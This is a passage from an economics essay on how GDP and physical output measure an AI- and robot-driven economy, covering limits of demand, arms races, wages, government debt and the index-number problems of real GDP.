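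How long machines could keep half of all spending depends on demand for the goods they make. An investor values a robot factory for what it will eventually sell. If people already have all the goods they want, another factory is worth very little, and its weight in GDP falls along with its price. The essay *Beyond AI Taking Jobs* points out that investment and government spending drove periods of remarkable growth in the United States, the Soviet Union and China, but that each of these periods ended.

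Military demand might last longer, because how much one country wants depends on how much its rival has. One reader said there is no limit to how expensive an arms race can get, and suggested that people might also try to remake the world to fit an ideology or religion. Space projects could also use almost any number of machines, and would avoid the limits on land and waste heat that would eventually constrain growth on Earth. The reader who had asked about the cars replied that these were very specific scenarios, and that he didn't see them as the normal continuation of today's economy.

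He has a point about the later doublings. For the first three or four, ordinary wants and building the new economy seem enough to keep GDP growing rapidly, provided that enough people have money to spend. After that, rapid growth would depend on new goods, rivalry between governments or very ambitious projects.

### When to use GDP and when to count machines

Binder measures physical output partly because prices would be disrupted, and partly because military power, employment and material abundance depend on how much gets built, whatever it costs. This is clearly right for military power. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, a country whose output of machine-made goods increased a thousandfold would report 25% more GDP, but it could make a thousand times as many drones. A rival that watched only GDP would badly underestimate the danger. Physical output is also the right measure for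 whether copper, electricity or land will run short, since a motor needs the same amount of copper however cheap the motor becomes.

A worker's wage depends on how much employers will pay for another hour of human work, and what that wage can buy depends on prices. A count of robots measures neither. GDP and the share of it that goes to workers are more useful for understanding wages.

The burden of government debt also depends on GDP measured in money. If a government owes as much as a year's GDP, and real GDP rises by 25% while the general price level stays the same, the debt falls to 80% of GDP, even if the output of machine-made goods has risen a thousandfold. But most rich countries rely heavily on taxes on wages and salaries, which could shrink as machines took over the work. Korinek and McKelvey therefore want finance ministries to track AI's capabilities as well as its revenue, because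 a forecast based on today's revenue could miss such a change.

GDP measures welfare well as long as the goods and people's tastes stay the same. In the same example, people with unlimited machine-made goods are exactly as well off as they would be with 25% more of everything. GDP becomes less reliable when new goods appear. Trammell imagines an economy whose only good is horses. If the number of horses kept doubling, real GDP would grow without limit, yet the owners might still prefer the life of a middle-class American. GDP can also leave out benefits, since free AI services add little or nothing to measured consumption.

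Real GDP growth can also depend on the order of events. Suppose horse lovers are rich this year and book lovers are rich next year, and the rich group's favourite always takes 80% of spending. Real GDP triples if horses double this year and books double next year, but rises by only a third if the order is reversed, even though both economies end up with twice as many horses and books. This is why Trammell says that real GDP "is not a quantity".

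Physical output has a similar problem when goods grow at different rates, because the total depends on how each good is weighted. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, an economy shifting to fast growth therefore has no single moment at which it doubles. Binder uses energy to measure this shift, and energy at least has a unit that doesn't change with prices.
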